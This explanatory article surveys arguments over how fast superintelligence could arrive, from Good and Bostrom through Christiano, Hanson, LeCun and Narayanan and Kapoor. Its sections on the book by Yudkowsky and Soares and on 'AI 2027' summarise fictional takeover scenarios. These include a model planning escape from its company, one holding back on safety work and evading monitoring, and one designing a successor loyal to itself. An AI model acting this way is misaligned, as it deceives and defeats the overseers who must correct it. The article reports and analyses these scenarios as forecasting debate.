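# Could superintelligence enter society all at once, and who has to explain how it would come about?

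## What it would mean for superintelligence to arrive all at once

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It remains hypothetical, and people who expect one disagree about how it would enter the world. Some picture a sudden arrival, in which society runs much as before one month and the next month contains a system that outthinks everybody and already has computing power, money and network access. Others think the arrival will be gradual, because AI and society change each other step by step, and each round of change leaves people better prepared for the next.

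The speed of the transition to superintelligence affects when people have to prepare for it. Over fifty years, the people living through it could deal with most of the risks as they arose, using better tools and information than anyone has now. If it took only two weeks, any protections would have to be in place before it began.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means an AI system about as capable as skilled humans across most intellectual work, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight, ranging from doing most economically valuable work to automating nearly all of AI research. The choice matters because AGI marks the start of what the field calls a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from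 roughly human level to far above it. The takeoff is longer if AGI is defined as matching the typical professional than if it is defined as matching the top expert in every field.

In an "instant introduction", a superintelligence begins to affect society widely within days or weeks, before institutions or rival systems have adjusted. This is different from a fast takeoff, which is a rapid increase in what AI systems can do. A fast takeoff makes an instant introduction easier to imagine, but either can happen without the other.

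### From Good to Bostrom

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the idea in a paper that History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates to 1965 and others date to 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though Good also made its benefits conditional on the machine being docile enough to explain how to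 control it.

A sequence of machines designing better machines could take an afternoon or a century, depending on how hard each improvement is to find. Late in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how fast it would go, and their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" is their shorthand for the fast version. Yudkowsky thought that an AI better than people at building AI could improve itself faster and faster and be able to take over the world within weeks, perhaps hours. Hanson expected something closer to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view that many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, each building on earlier inventions, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

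The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the standard terms for this question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which has a chapter on the speed of takeoff. As Sarma and colleagues report, he classifies takeoffs by how much time passes between human-level AI and superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades to centuries, a moderate one takes months to years, and a fast one takes minutes to days.

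*Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction that draws loosely on Bostrom's book, uses an example to show how much the speed of the transition depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose chimpanzees are at 30, the average human at 100 and Einstein at 200. If machines reach the chimpanzee's level in 2035 and gain two points a year, they match the average human in 2070 and Einstein in 2120, which leaves half a century for people to work alongside them. But the human range may be much narrower than that scale allows, because evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and only about five million more to get to humans. If chimpanzees are instead at 60, the average human at 98 and Einstein at 100, machines gaining the same two points a year match the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. The numbers are made up and the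 evolutionary argument is loose, but the example shows that steady progress could take machines from the average human's level to Einstein's in about a year.

### Why a "slow" takeoff is still fast

To apply Bostrom's scale, somebody has to decide when AI has reached human level, and people will not agree on that. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that needs only figures for world output, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. A takeoff counts as slow if output completes a doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.)

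"Slow" is a strange word for this, since a doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. In *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, Christiano lists how long each doubling of economic output since the year 0 has taken. The first took 1,000 years and the shortest took 15, ending in 1975. Doublings since then have taken 20 years or more. Christiano's series shows lower growth than reported GDP, but he chose it because he trusted its comparison with earlier centuries more. A reader of the post pointed to annual growth of around 6 per cent in the mid-1960s, which would mean a doubling in about twelve years. A four-year doubling would be three to four times faster than anything on record, depending on which figure is used. CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, also notes in its textbook that the "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with the fast one.

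Christiano's test rules out a sudden jump in growth with no gradual acceleration before it. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for past cases in which economic output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times as many. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years without ever having doubled in as few as 4,000. A second, less certain case falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming. The industrial revolution does not qualify. In Christiano's list, each doubling took at least a third as long as the one before it.

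That record supports the gradual view fairly well if world output is the right measure, but Yudkowsky thinks it is the wrong one. In a long written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he said he expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until the world ends abruptly. In his view, too many things keep output on its trend for better AI to shift it early. He gave the example of vaccines. People can already design one in a day, and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so a system that did the design work in an hour would change almost nothing. On his account, growth stays on trend until some system can get round the bureaucracy altogether.

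Output can also lag simply because the part of the economy that AI drives starts small. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows this by separating that part from everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of world output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. In the fifth year the world economy grows by a little over 4 per cent, which few people would find alarming. In the tenth it grows by 30 per cent, even though the AI part's growth rate hasn't changed. If the AI part grew faster, the four-year doubling might not arrive in time to serve as a warning.

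### How fast AI improves and how fast it spreads

Christiano's test, then, mixes the speed at which AI capabilities improve with the speed of diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology into use by firms, governments and people. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson defined takeoff by capability alone. He measured the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

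Sarma and colleagues build much of their review on the distinction between when a system with some capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when that capability reaches widely used products; and when it begins to shift productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Language models drafted most of the review's prose and the human researchers checked it, so it is more useful as a survey of positions than as new evidence.

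In a 2023 survey, AI researchers placed these moments decades apart. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to put the machines to work. Rephrasing the questions can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years, which explains some of the 69-year gap but not most of it.

There are precedents for both slow and fast change. Productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power, so ChatGPT's growth is weaker evidence than it seems of how quickly AI will change the way organisations work. But software spreads over existing networks, and a sufficiently capable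 system might help with its own deployment, which neither electric motors nor earlier software could do.

If the two speeds are separate, one can be fast while the other is slow, and calling the whole change "fast" or "slow" hides this. Capabilities could advance quickly inside a laboratory while the economy barely changes. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this case especially worrying, since outsiders would know little about what the laboratory had until it decided to release it. Or capabilities could improve modestly while firms adopt each improvement at once, which would change the economy a great deal. People who expect a gradual takeoff mostly think that capability and use will stay closely linked, while those who expect a rapid one think the link could break.

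### What "all at once" bundles together

People who talk about superintelligence arriving all at once usually combine three claims. The first is that there is a capability jump, an advance far larger than expected from the earlier trend. The second is that the chips, money, accounts and network access the system would need to act on a large scale already exist, and that it can use them. The third is that society has not adjusted. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

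A sudden jump in capability may, by itself, change very little in the first week. Suppose a university group tries a new training method, expecting a system slightly better than last year's, and finds that it beats every specialist on campus at their own subject. But each answer ties up the group's entire computing cluster for a day, and the system has no money and no connection to anything outside the building. The country has also had licences, inspectors and rehearsed emergency plans for such a discovery for years.

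Suppose that only the resources are in place. Over twenty years, AI systems gradually take over the running of ports, power grids and payment networks. Each version is a little better than the last, in line with the published trend, and eventually one passes the best humans at nearly everything. It has enormous resources from its first day because people handed them over piece by piece, while also bringing in auditors, training judges to handle disputes, and setting up rival systems to check its work.

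Society would not have adjusted if a company improved its system by the same small amount every month for four years, showed it to nobody, and then released it. The staff would have seen steady progress, but the public would see four years of improvement in one day. Schools, employers and regulators would have made no preparations. Yet the system would have little computing power to act with, because the company would own few chips, enough to serve only a few thousand customers, and would need years to obtain more.

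That last case would be much more worrying if the company had a huge stock of idle chips and ready access to the world's networks. The public could then face superintelligence all at once, even though progress had been perfectly smooth. Sudden arrival therefore does not strictly require a jump in capability, because secrecy can have the same effect. CeSIA makes a related distinction between the speed of a takeoff and its continuity, since even a very fast takeoff may involve no sudden break. Steadily rising test scores are good evidence against jumps in whatever the tests measure, but they give outsiders no evidence about a system that its developer has not let them test.

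Each side of this dispute asks the other for an explanation. Sceptics ask how a superintelligence would come to arrive suddenly. A story that begins with one already running, connected and well funded leaves out how somebody built it, paid for it and connected it while nobody else kept pace. Sceptics want those steps described in enough detail to check.

People who take the scenario seriously ask sceptics in return what would stop it. They argue that if AI can become able to do AI research, and the chips and networks already exist, something would have to hold events to a pace that society can follow. Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on much the same point in 2021. He argued that expecting a smooth path is itself a specific claim about how advances in AI turn into effects on the world, and that anyone who makes this claim needs to argue for it.

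## The case for a sudden arrival with resources already in place

People who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly have an account of how it would happen. The full version has five premises, though most versions leave some out.

1. A developer builds an AI system that can do most of the work of AI research, and sets it to work on its own successor.
2. Progress inside the company speeds up, because each better system is also a better researcher.
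3. The company can run the finished system in a great many copies straight away, on machines that already exist.
4. The copies work much faster than people, and each can pass on what it learns to all the others, so together they outdo any human organisation.
5. People outside the company learn of all this late.

If all five are true, a superintelligence could start changing society within days or weeks of its completion, and hardly anyone outside would have prepared.

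The argument depends heavily on copying. A brilliant human takes twenty years to raise and educate, and the next one has to start from nothing. A trained AI model is a file, so anyone with enough machines can run the thousandth copy as easily as the first, with all the same knowledge.

### Idle machines and a decisive lead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first people supply all the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, the effort grows with the system's own ability, and a fast takeoff follows unless further improvements get harder at least as quickly.

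Bostrom thinks overhangs could make the early improvements easy. An overhang is a stock of resources that already exist and that a new system could use at once. If human-level AI is waiting on a missing idea and not on better machines, the machines will be cheap and plentiful by the time somebody has the idea. The new software could then run at great speed, or in thousands of copies, from its first day. Digitised text is another overhang, since a system that had just learned to read well would find much of what people have written waiting online. (Developers have already used up a good deal of that one by training language models on it.)

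*Superintelligence FAQ* gives figures for the hardware argument. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used about a two-hundredth of the computing power of TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer. A human-level AI moved from a machine like AlphaGo's to one like TaihuLight might or might not become cleverer. But even if it had exactly the same thoughts, it would have them two hundred times faster, and a discovery that used to take it five years would take little more than a week.

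In the same introduction, the system then works on improving itself. It starts at a rate of forty breakthroughs a year, and each one makes it 10 per cent faster. The first takes about nine days and the next a little over eight. The waits shrink so quickly that, on paper, the system makes infinitely many breakthroughs in about a hundred days, by the middle of April. This assumes that later breakthroughs are no harder to find than the first, and the FAQ acknowledges that the cycle would stop at some physical limit.

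Bostrom then argues that a fast takeoff could give the first project a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. Whether it does depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with how far behind the next project is. If the second project is six months behind and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun. In a ten-year takeoff, a six-month lead matters much less, and several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

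Bostrom's argument depends on rapid improvement, and overhangs are one of his main reasons to expect it. Secrecy would help the leader, but the argument doesn't require it, because rivals could watch a takeoff lasting a few days and still be too late to respond.

A new system would also need money and access. The FAQ suggests that it could persuade people or break into computer networks. Its example of getting rich from nothing is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who posted a design to an internet forum, kept a store of the currency and became a multibillionaire. The example is weaker than it looks because the coins took years to become worth that much. The FAQ argues more convincingly that the system's owners would give it access themselves. A superintelligence sealed in a cave might be safe, but it would be useless, and once its owners asked it for a cancer cure and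 manufactured what it described, it would be affecting the world outside.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely less on speed in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow a modern AI rather than write its goals into it, adjusting billions of numbers until it does well in training. Its goals may then match the developers' intentions only in situations like those it trained on. They compare this to human evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food provided energy. People went on to invent sweeteners that provide almost none. In their view, a superintelligence with similarly unplanned goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people live on and no reason to leave them any, and it would win the conflict. They think this holds for any superintelligence built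 with methods like today's, so they want an international halt to its development.

In the book's illustrative story, a company gives a new model called Sable a night on 200,000 chips to work on unsolved mathematics problems, and Sable uses some of that time to plan how to escape the company's control. The company had already bought the chips for its own purposes. But the book's conclusion doesn't depend on this story or on any particular speed. It requires a system far more capable than people, with some means of acting on the world. The authors claim to know the outcome of building such a system better than the steps that would lead to it. Their argument doesn't require automated research or late discovery.

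They do need the premise, missing from the list of five, that the system's aims conflict with human survival. A superintelligence that arrived overnight and obeyed its owners would cause enormous upheaval and might give them frightening power, but it wouldn't lead to the outcome in the book's title.

### From research assistant to superintelligence in two years

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed version of this case. It is a story, published in April 2025, that uses all five premises and puts dates on them. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and each system helps to build the next. In the table, "research speed" means how fast OpenBrain improves its training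 methods, compared with how fast it would improve them without AI.

| Date in the story | System | Copies | Research speed | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | not stated | 1.5 times | OpenBrain, then the public |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | thousands by March | 3 times | OpenBrain only |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 4 times | OpenBrain; the public gets a weaker version in July |
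| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 times | OpenBrain only |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | 400,000 | not stated | OpenBrain, then senior officials; the public in mid-2028 |

Agent-1 writes code well but needs close management. Agent-2 trains continuously, learning each day from data that the previous day's version produced. Copies of Agent-2 find the two advances behind Agent-3. The first lets a model pass far more information between reasoning steps than it could by writing notes to itself in words. The second is a better way to train a model on the results of its own long, compute-intensive efforts.

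In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-3 is a better programmer than any human, and its copies are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster, because experiments still need chips and Agent-3 has poor judgement about which experiments are worth running. OpenBrain trains it to choose them better, and by August research is 25 times faster. Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research as a whole. Its copies think about fifty times as fast as people, which makes them equivalent to some fifteen million researchers at human speed, and they make a year's progress every week. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't estimate faster progress because they expect a severe shortage of chips for experiments.

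Few people outside OpenBrain know how advanced its AI is. The company keeps Agent-2 to itself because of what it could do if it escaped, and tells only about 200 of its researchers and 50 officials. The British government's AI institute has an agreement to examine models before deployment, but this covers only releases to outside customers, so the institute is told nothing. China learns more than America's allies do because its spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The public first hears about Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*.

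According to the memo, Agent-4 seems to be working against its makers. Agent-3, which helps to monitor it, had found that Agent-4 did better on some safety work with noise added to its internal workings, as if it had been holding back on purpose. A committee of company managers and officials has to decide whether to go on using it. China's leading AI company is two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to continue. (The authors also wrote a second ending, in which the vote goes the other way and OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 down.)

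Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gives such good advice that officials keep trusting it with more responsibility, so it doesn't need to escape. By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to control what happens. According to AI 2027, a system in this position might try to escape from its data centre but would more likely stay and let its owners promote it. In 2028, Agent-5 directs human workers as they build factories that are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029, the American and Chinese systems make a deal and hand over to a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

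Even this story unfolds over more than three years. Eight months pass between the first superhuman programmer and Agent-5, about eight more before the public can use Agent-5, and another two years before the story ends. Society reacts to AI in the meantime with protests, subpoenas and job training programmes. But governments and firms spend 2027 adjusting to systems one or two generations behind the ones inside OpenBrain, and the sudden part for them is finding out how far behind they are.

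*AI 2027* depends on automated research, a large speed-up and hundreds of thousands of AI copies. It depends on late discovery less than it seems to, because the leak comes while the committee could still stop, and the majority decides to carry on for fear of a Chinese lead. A reader can accept everything about the technology and still reject the ending if they think the two governments would agree to slow down or the company would become too afraid to continue.

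Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that the team's median date for AGI is somewhat later than the story's date, which is closer to their mode, the single most likely date. The median is later because AGI could come decades after the mode but not decades before it.

### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for something weaker than a sudden arrival. They expect AI to produce in ten years about as much technological progress as would take a hundred at today's pace. That is about a year's progress every five weeks, which is extremely fast but still leaves time for events to follow one another in public view.

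MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year worldwide. For AI, they multiply two trends from early 2025. The computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5 times a year, and improvements in training let each unit of that power do roughly ten times as much as a year earlier. At those rates, the number of AI researchers of a given ability could grow 25-fold in a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the research. But if it continues after AI does as much research as all humans combined, total research effort rises thirteenfold in the first year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to reach that level within two decades and could well do so within years.

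More research effort doesn't bring progress in proportion, and they allow for this with a formula that economists use for the growth of ideas:

*g* = α × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

Here *g* is the rate at which technology improves, *S* is research effort, *A* is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent on *S* means that twice as many researchers produce only about 1.7 times the progress, since some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent on *A* means that ideas get harder to find. For technology to advance at ten times its usual rate for a decade, research effort has to jump about twentyfold at the start and then grow by 40 per cent a year, for a total increase of roughly 600 times.

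In their conservative case, training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over the decade, which by the formula gives more than three centuries of progress. Because laboratories, machinery and drug trials would slow some fields, they raise the requirement to 10,000 times to be safe, which is still far below ten million.

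The margin is smaller than it seems, though, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If extra researchers soon run out of things to do because each experiment has to wait for the one before, progress might rise only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then give a speed-up only slightly above the tenfold target, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In that scenario, they say, the case is no longer clear. The conclusion therefore depends a good deal on whether millions of AI researchers can work usefully in parallel.

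MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument needs only two of the premises behind a sudden arrival, which are AI that can replace human researchers and a growing number of machines to run it on. They give roughly even odds that AI research would become self-reinforcing and accelerate, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on that, or on a secret project or a single leader. They expect robot industry to grow fairly gradually at first, because people will have to help build the first robots.

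They worry that people and institutions won't speed up along with the technology. To show this, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. On their account, society could fail to adjust even if no one hid anything from it, because people who could see the missiles would still have too little time to think.

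### Whether the story makes the case look stronger than it is

*AI 2027* has persuaded many more people than a production function could, which bothers Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims companies make for language models. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus argues that it persuades people through its narrative technique rather than its forecasting. He cites a well-known finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people tend to judge a detailed, vivid story more probable than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable.

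He calculates that if the story requires eight separate things to happen, each with a generous 5 per cent chance and none affecting the others, the chance of all eight is about four in a hundred billion. But the result depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent figure, which he made up. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the result is about one in six. The steps also affect each other, since a company whose AI has taken over programming is more likely to automate the rest of its research. Any sufficiently detailed story about the future, including one in which nothing much happens, is very unlikely to come true exactly as told. The calculation is therefore evidence against OpenBrain's particular history, but weak evidence about the chance of reaching superintelligence quickly by some other route.

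Marcus's complaint about mechanism is harder to answer. He says the story presents five agents, each more impressive than the last, without showing how anyone would build the next one, and that it tends to turn to politics when a reader would want engineering. For instance, Agent-3 appears in a briefing for the president. This criticism is a little unfair, because Kokotajlo and colleagues name the techniques behind Agent-3 and discuss them in appendices. But naming a technique is not evidence that it would produce so large an advance, or that it would arrive by March. They describe the fourfold speed-up from Agent-3 as an uncertain best guess.

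Kokotajlo and colleagues say that Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote their material to make it engaging. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland accepted that a vague forecast is more likely to come true than a detailed one. He thinks the detail is still worth including because it forces forecasters to work out how events would fit together and gives other people something definite to dispute.

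Alexander has said he hoped readers would find the story wrong and write their own. Lunt quotes this in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, calls the scenario way off, and gives his own predictions. The AI Futures Project has since applied the method to policy. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a given proposal makes the world better, and reports that many proposals for handling AGI fail this test.

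This is a good defence of writing scenarios, though it gives no reason to believe this one. A sceptic can change one number in a scenario and follow the effect, which a general warning doesn't allow. If the speed-up stayed at the scenario's March 2027 level of four, a year of progress would take three months, rather than the week it takes Agent-4's copies.

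## The case that AI and society change together

People who expect a gradual transition think stories like *AI 2027* skip most of what would happen on the way to superintelligence, so smaller numbers alone wouldn't satisfy them. They give several different reasons, and a fact that refutes one may not refute the others.

Christiano, Hanson and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that there will be no capability jump. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that one could happen but argue that its effects would spread slowly. The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether there has to be a single superintelligent system.

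### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that for most technologies, a slightly worse version is easier to build and nearly as valuable. If many people are trying to build something, somebody will build the worse version first and put it to use. So AI that could raise world output by 50 per cent in a year should arrive before AI that could double it, and Christiano thinks the gap between the two is more likely to be years than months. By the time growth became explosive, AI would already be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year.

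The argument depends on competition. For a company to surprise everyone with a vast improvement, it and all its rivals must have passed up some easy way of improving their systems, for long enough that the possible gains accumulated. That can happen in a neglected field with a handful of researchers, but it seems much less likely in an industry where several rich companies are looking for the same improvements.

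Christiano uses the same reasoning against particular arguments for a fast takeoff. He argues that if an advanced system could improve itself, a weaker one could have done so earlier and more slowly. And if training at a larger scale makes a model far more capable, somebody will probably have trained an intermediate one first.

Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. A bomb with slightly too little uranium to sustain a chain reaction doesn't work at all. Intelligence might have a similar threshold, and the best evidence he sees for one is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. If the last AI before AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would generate very little revenue and give almost no warning of AGI.

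His reply is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science. It favoured whatever helped individuals at the time, and humanity's collective power came almost as a side effect. Developers will be trying to make every system useful, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee will be far more useful than the animal. This is a good answer, but developers can only work towards abilities they know how to measure, so an ability that nobody was measuring could still appear without a useful weaker version before it.

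Christiano expects a slow takeoff but still gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He says AI would change the world more, and earlier, in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because weaker systems will already have transformed a great deal by the time AGI exists.

### Innovation spread over many firms

Hanson argues that an economy grows by collecting innovations and spreading them, and that spreading them usually matters more than inventing them. Any one firm or country produces only a small share of the innovations it uses, so small parts of the world find it hard to grow much faster than the whole for long. Those that have managed it, such as the great civilisations of the past, later declined.

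He takes a similar view of human intelligence. People had large brains for half a million years before they achieved much with them. Hanson thinks culture eventually set humans apart, by letting each generation build on what others had learned. If so, a single very clever machine would be less powerful than its cleverness suggests. A laboratory that owned one would still depend on other people's progress in chips, power stations and materials, and it would do better trading with them than working alone.

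Hanson judges how close advanced AI is by the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply than people. By that measure, he thinks it quite possible that people will still do some jobs better than machines in 2100.

But a company that runs hundreds of thousands of copies of one system can spread an innovation among them almost at once. If the slow spread of ideas has limited growth, copying removes much of that limit, at least for work the copies can do by themselves. Hanson's opponents have also questioned who counts as part of the world that grows together. Horses were part of the economy until people stopped needing them for transport. Trade gives a fast-growing group a reason to share its growth with others only while they have something to offer.

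### Many services and no single newcomer

In 2019 Drexler described a future in which AI is a large collection of specialised services. To build a bridge, a company would use one service to draft designs, another to check the stresses and a third to estimate the cost. Each would have a limited task and a limited budget, and would stop when it finished. Together, the services could eventually do everything that people imagine a superintelligence doing.

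AI research would be among those tasks. One service might suggest new training methods and another might test them, and the results would go into the next generation of services. Research could therefore speed up a great deal without any one system redesigning itself or pursuing plans of its own. Drexler's argument is thus compatible with a fast takeoff, and even with a capability jump, but it removes the newcomer, a single agent with its own aims that might use a sudden advantage against everyone else.

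Companies have since worked hard on agents that carry out a long task from start to finish, because customers would rather not manage a dozen services themselves. That counts against Drexler's picture as a forecast. His picture still shows that AI could become extremely capable without taking the form that the more frightening stories assume, and developers could choose to build it the way he describes.

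### "Not going to be an event"

Yann LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2024. That year, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that human-level AI is "not going to be an event" and that "it's going to be gradual progress". He thinks films have popularised the idea that somebody will discover the secret of intelligence, turn on a machine and have AGI.

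LeCun thinks no single discovery will produce human-level AI, because a system as capable as a person would have to learn how the physical world works, remember what it has learned, reason, and break large plans into smaller ones. Each of these abilities needs its own techniques, and developers then have to make them work together. He expected that to take at least a decade and probably much longer. Along the way, developers would build systems about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot, and correct their behaviour before building more intelligent ones.

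LeCun also argues that nobody will get far ahead, because knowledge spreads. He says other researchers reproduced AlphaGo within three months without detailed information about it. Once people know something is possible, they think it worth the time to do it themselves, and staff who change companies take their knowledge with them.

A three-month lead is short if the takeoff lasts ten years. But in *AI 2027* the leading company's rivals are also only months behind, and their closeness frightens everyone without protecting anyone. So the argument from leaks works only if progress is also fairly slow.

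LeCun has since left Meta and become executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports his remarks at that year's India AI Impact Summit. When asked whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he answered, "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime. He said AI was still missing something big, since it could win mathematical olympiads but couldn't learn to drive with twenty hours of practice, as a seventeen-year-old can. He also rejected the idea that superintelligence would suddenly bring abundance, because sharing the benefits is a political matter.

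LeCun's view about when superintelligence will come is in tension with his view about how it will come. If today's systems lack something big, somebody may one day find it when the world is already full of chips bought for other purposes. This is close to Bostrom's hardware overhang. LeCun can answer that several ideas are missing and that researchers will find them one at a time. He may well be right, but this answer doesn't follow from his doubts about current AI.

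### Four stages with separate speeds

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that sudden improvements in AI methods are certainly possible. But they doubt that these could have sudden economic effects, because an improvement has to pass through four stages before it changes society.

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model.
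2. Companies turn the method into products.
3. People and firms decide to use the products.
4. Organisations, laws and habits change to suit them.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and the limits are lowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as whether somebody is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why people are cautious. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

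The middle stages are also slow because products improve through use. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, became better at chess than any human in a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle, in which better software allows more driving, which provides better data. But their development took more than two decades, because developers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each one. Some new knowledge, such as about drugs or economic policy, requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies won't and shouldn't let developers speed up these experiments very much.

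Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress comes from repeated exchanges between research and everyday use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, in which a laboratory builds superintelligence in relative isolation. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a company that kept its best system secret would deprive it of the experience it needed to become good at most real work.

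In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. A more capable medical model still needs a regulator's approval and a hospital willing to use it.

This argument is convincing for hospitals, but less so for a system that needs nobody's approval. The four stages describe customers who decide to adopt a product, and the victims of a computer break-in make no such decision. A company can also use a powerful system internally for months before selling it, and can connect it to outside networks during that time. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, which is true only if deployment includes internal use.

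Their comparison between AlphaZero and self-driving cars also leaves open the important case of AI research. Much of this research happens on computers, where a failed experiment wastes chips and time but hurts nobody. That makes it more like chess than driving, though experiments can still take a long time to run. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is nowhere near able to improve itself, and that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence in any case. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Scott Alexander has disputed their views on self-improvement and on how quickly AI is spreading.

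### What a gradual path would protect

In the gradualist view, AI capabilities and institutions would co-evolve, changing in response to each other over years, and a new system would enter a world that earlier systems had already changed. Gradualists usually think this slower process would make people safer as well as give them more time.

Christiano thinks even a relatively weak forerunner of AGI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it had appeared in 2018. In a world that already had many such systems, the same one might already be outdated. How dangerous a system is therefore depends on what systems everyone else has when it arrives.

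LeCun expects other people to have their own AI. If somebody's system goes rogue, people can use well-behaved ones against it, which he compares to a police force. He also expects people to use AI assistants to deal with the digital world, so a system built to deceive them would first have to get past an assistant at least as clever as itself. The assistant would work much like a spam filter, and most people would never see the attempt.

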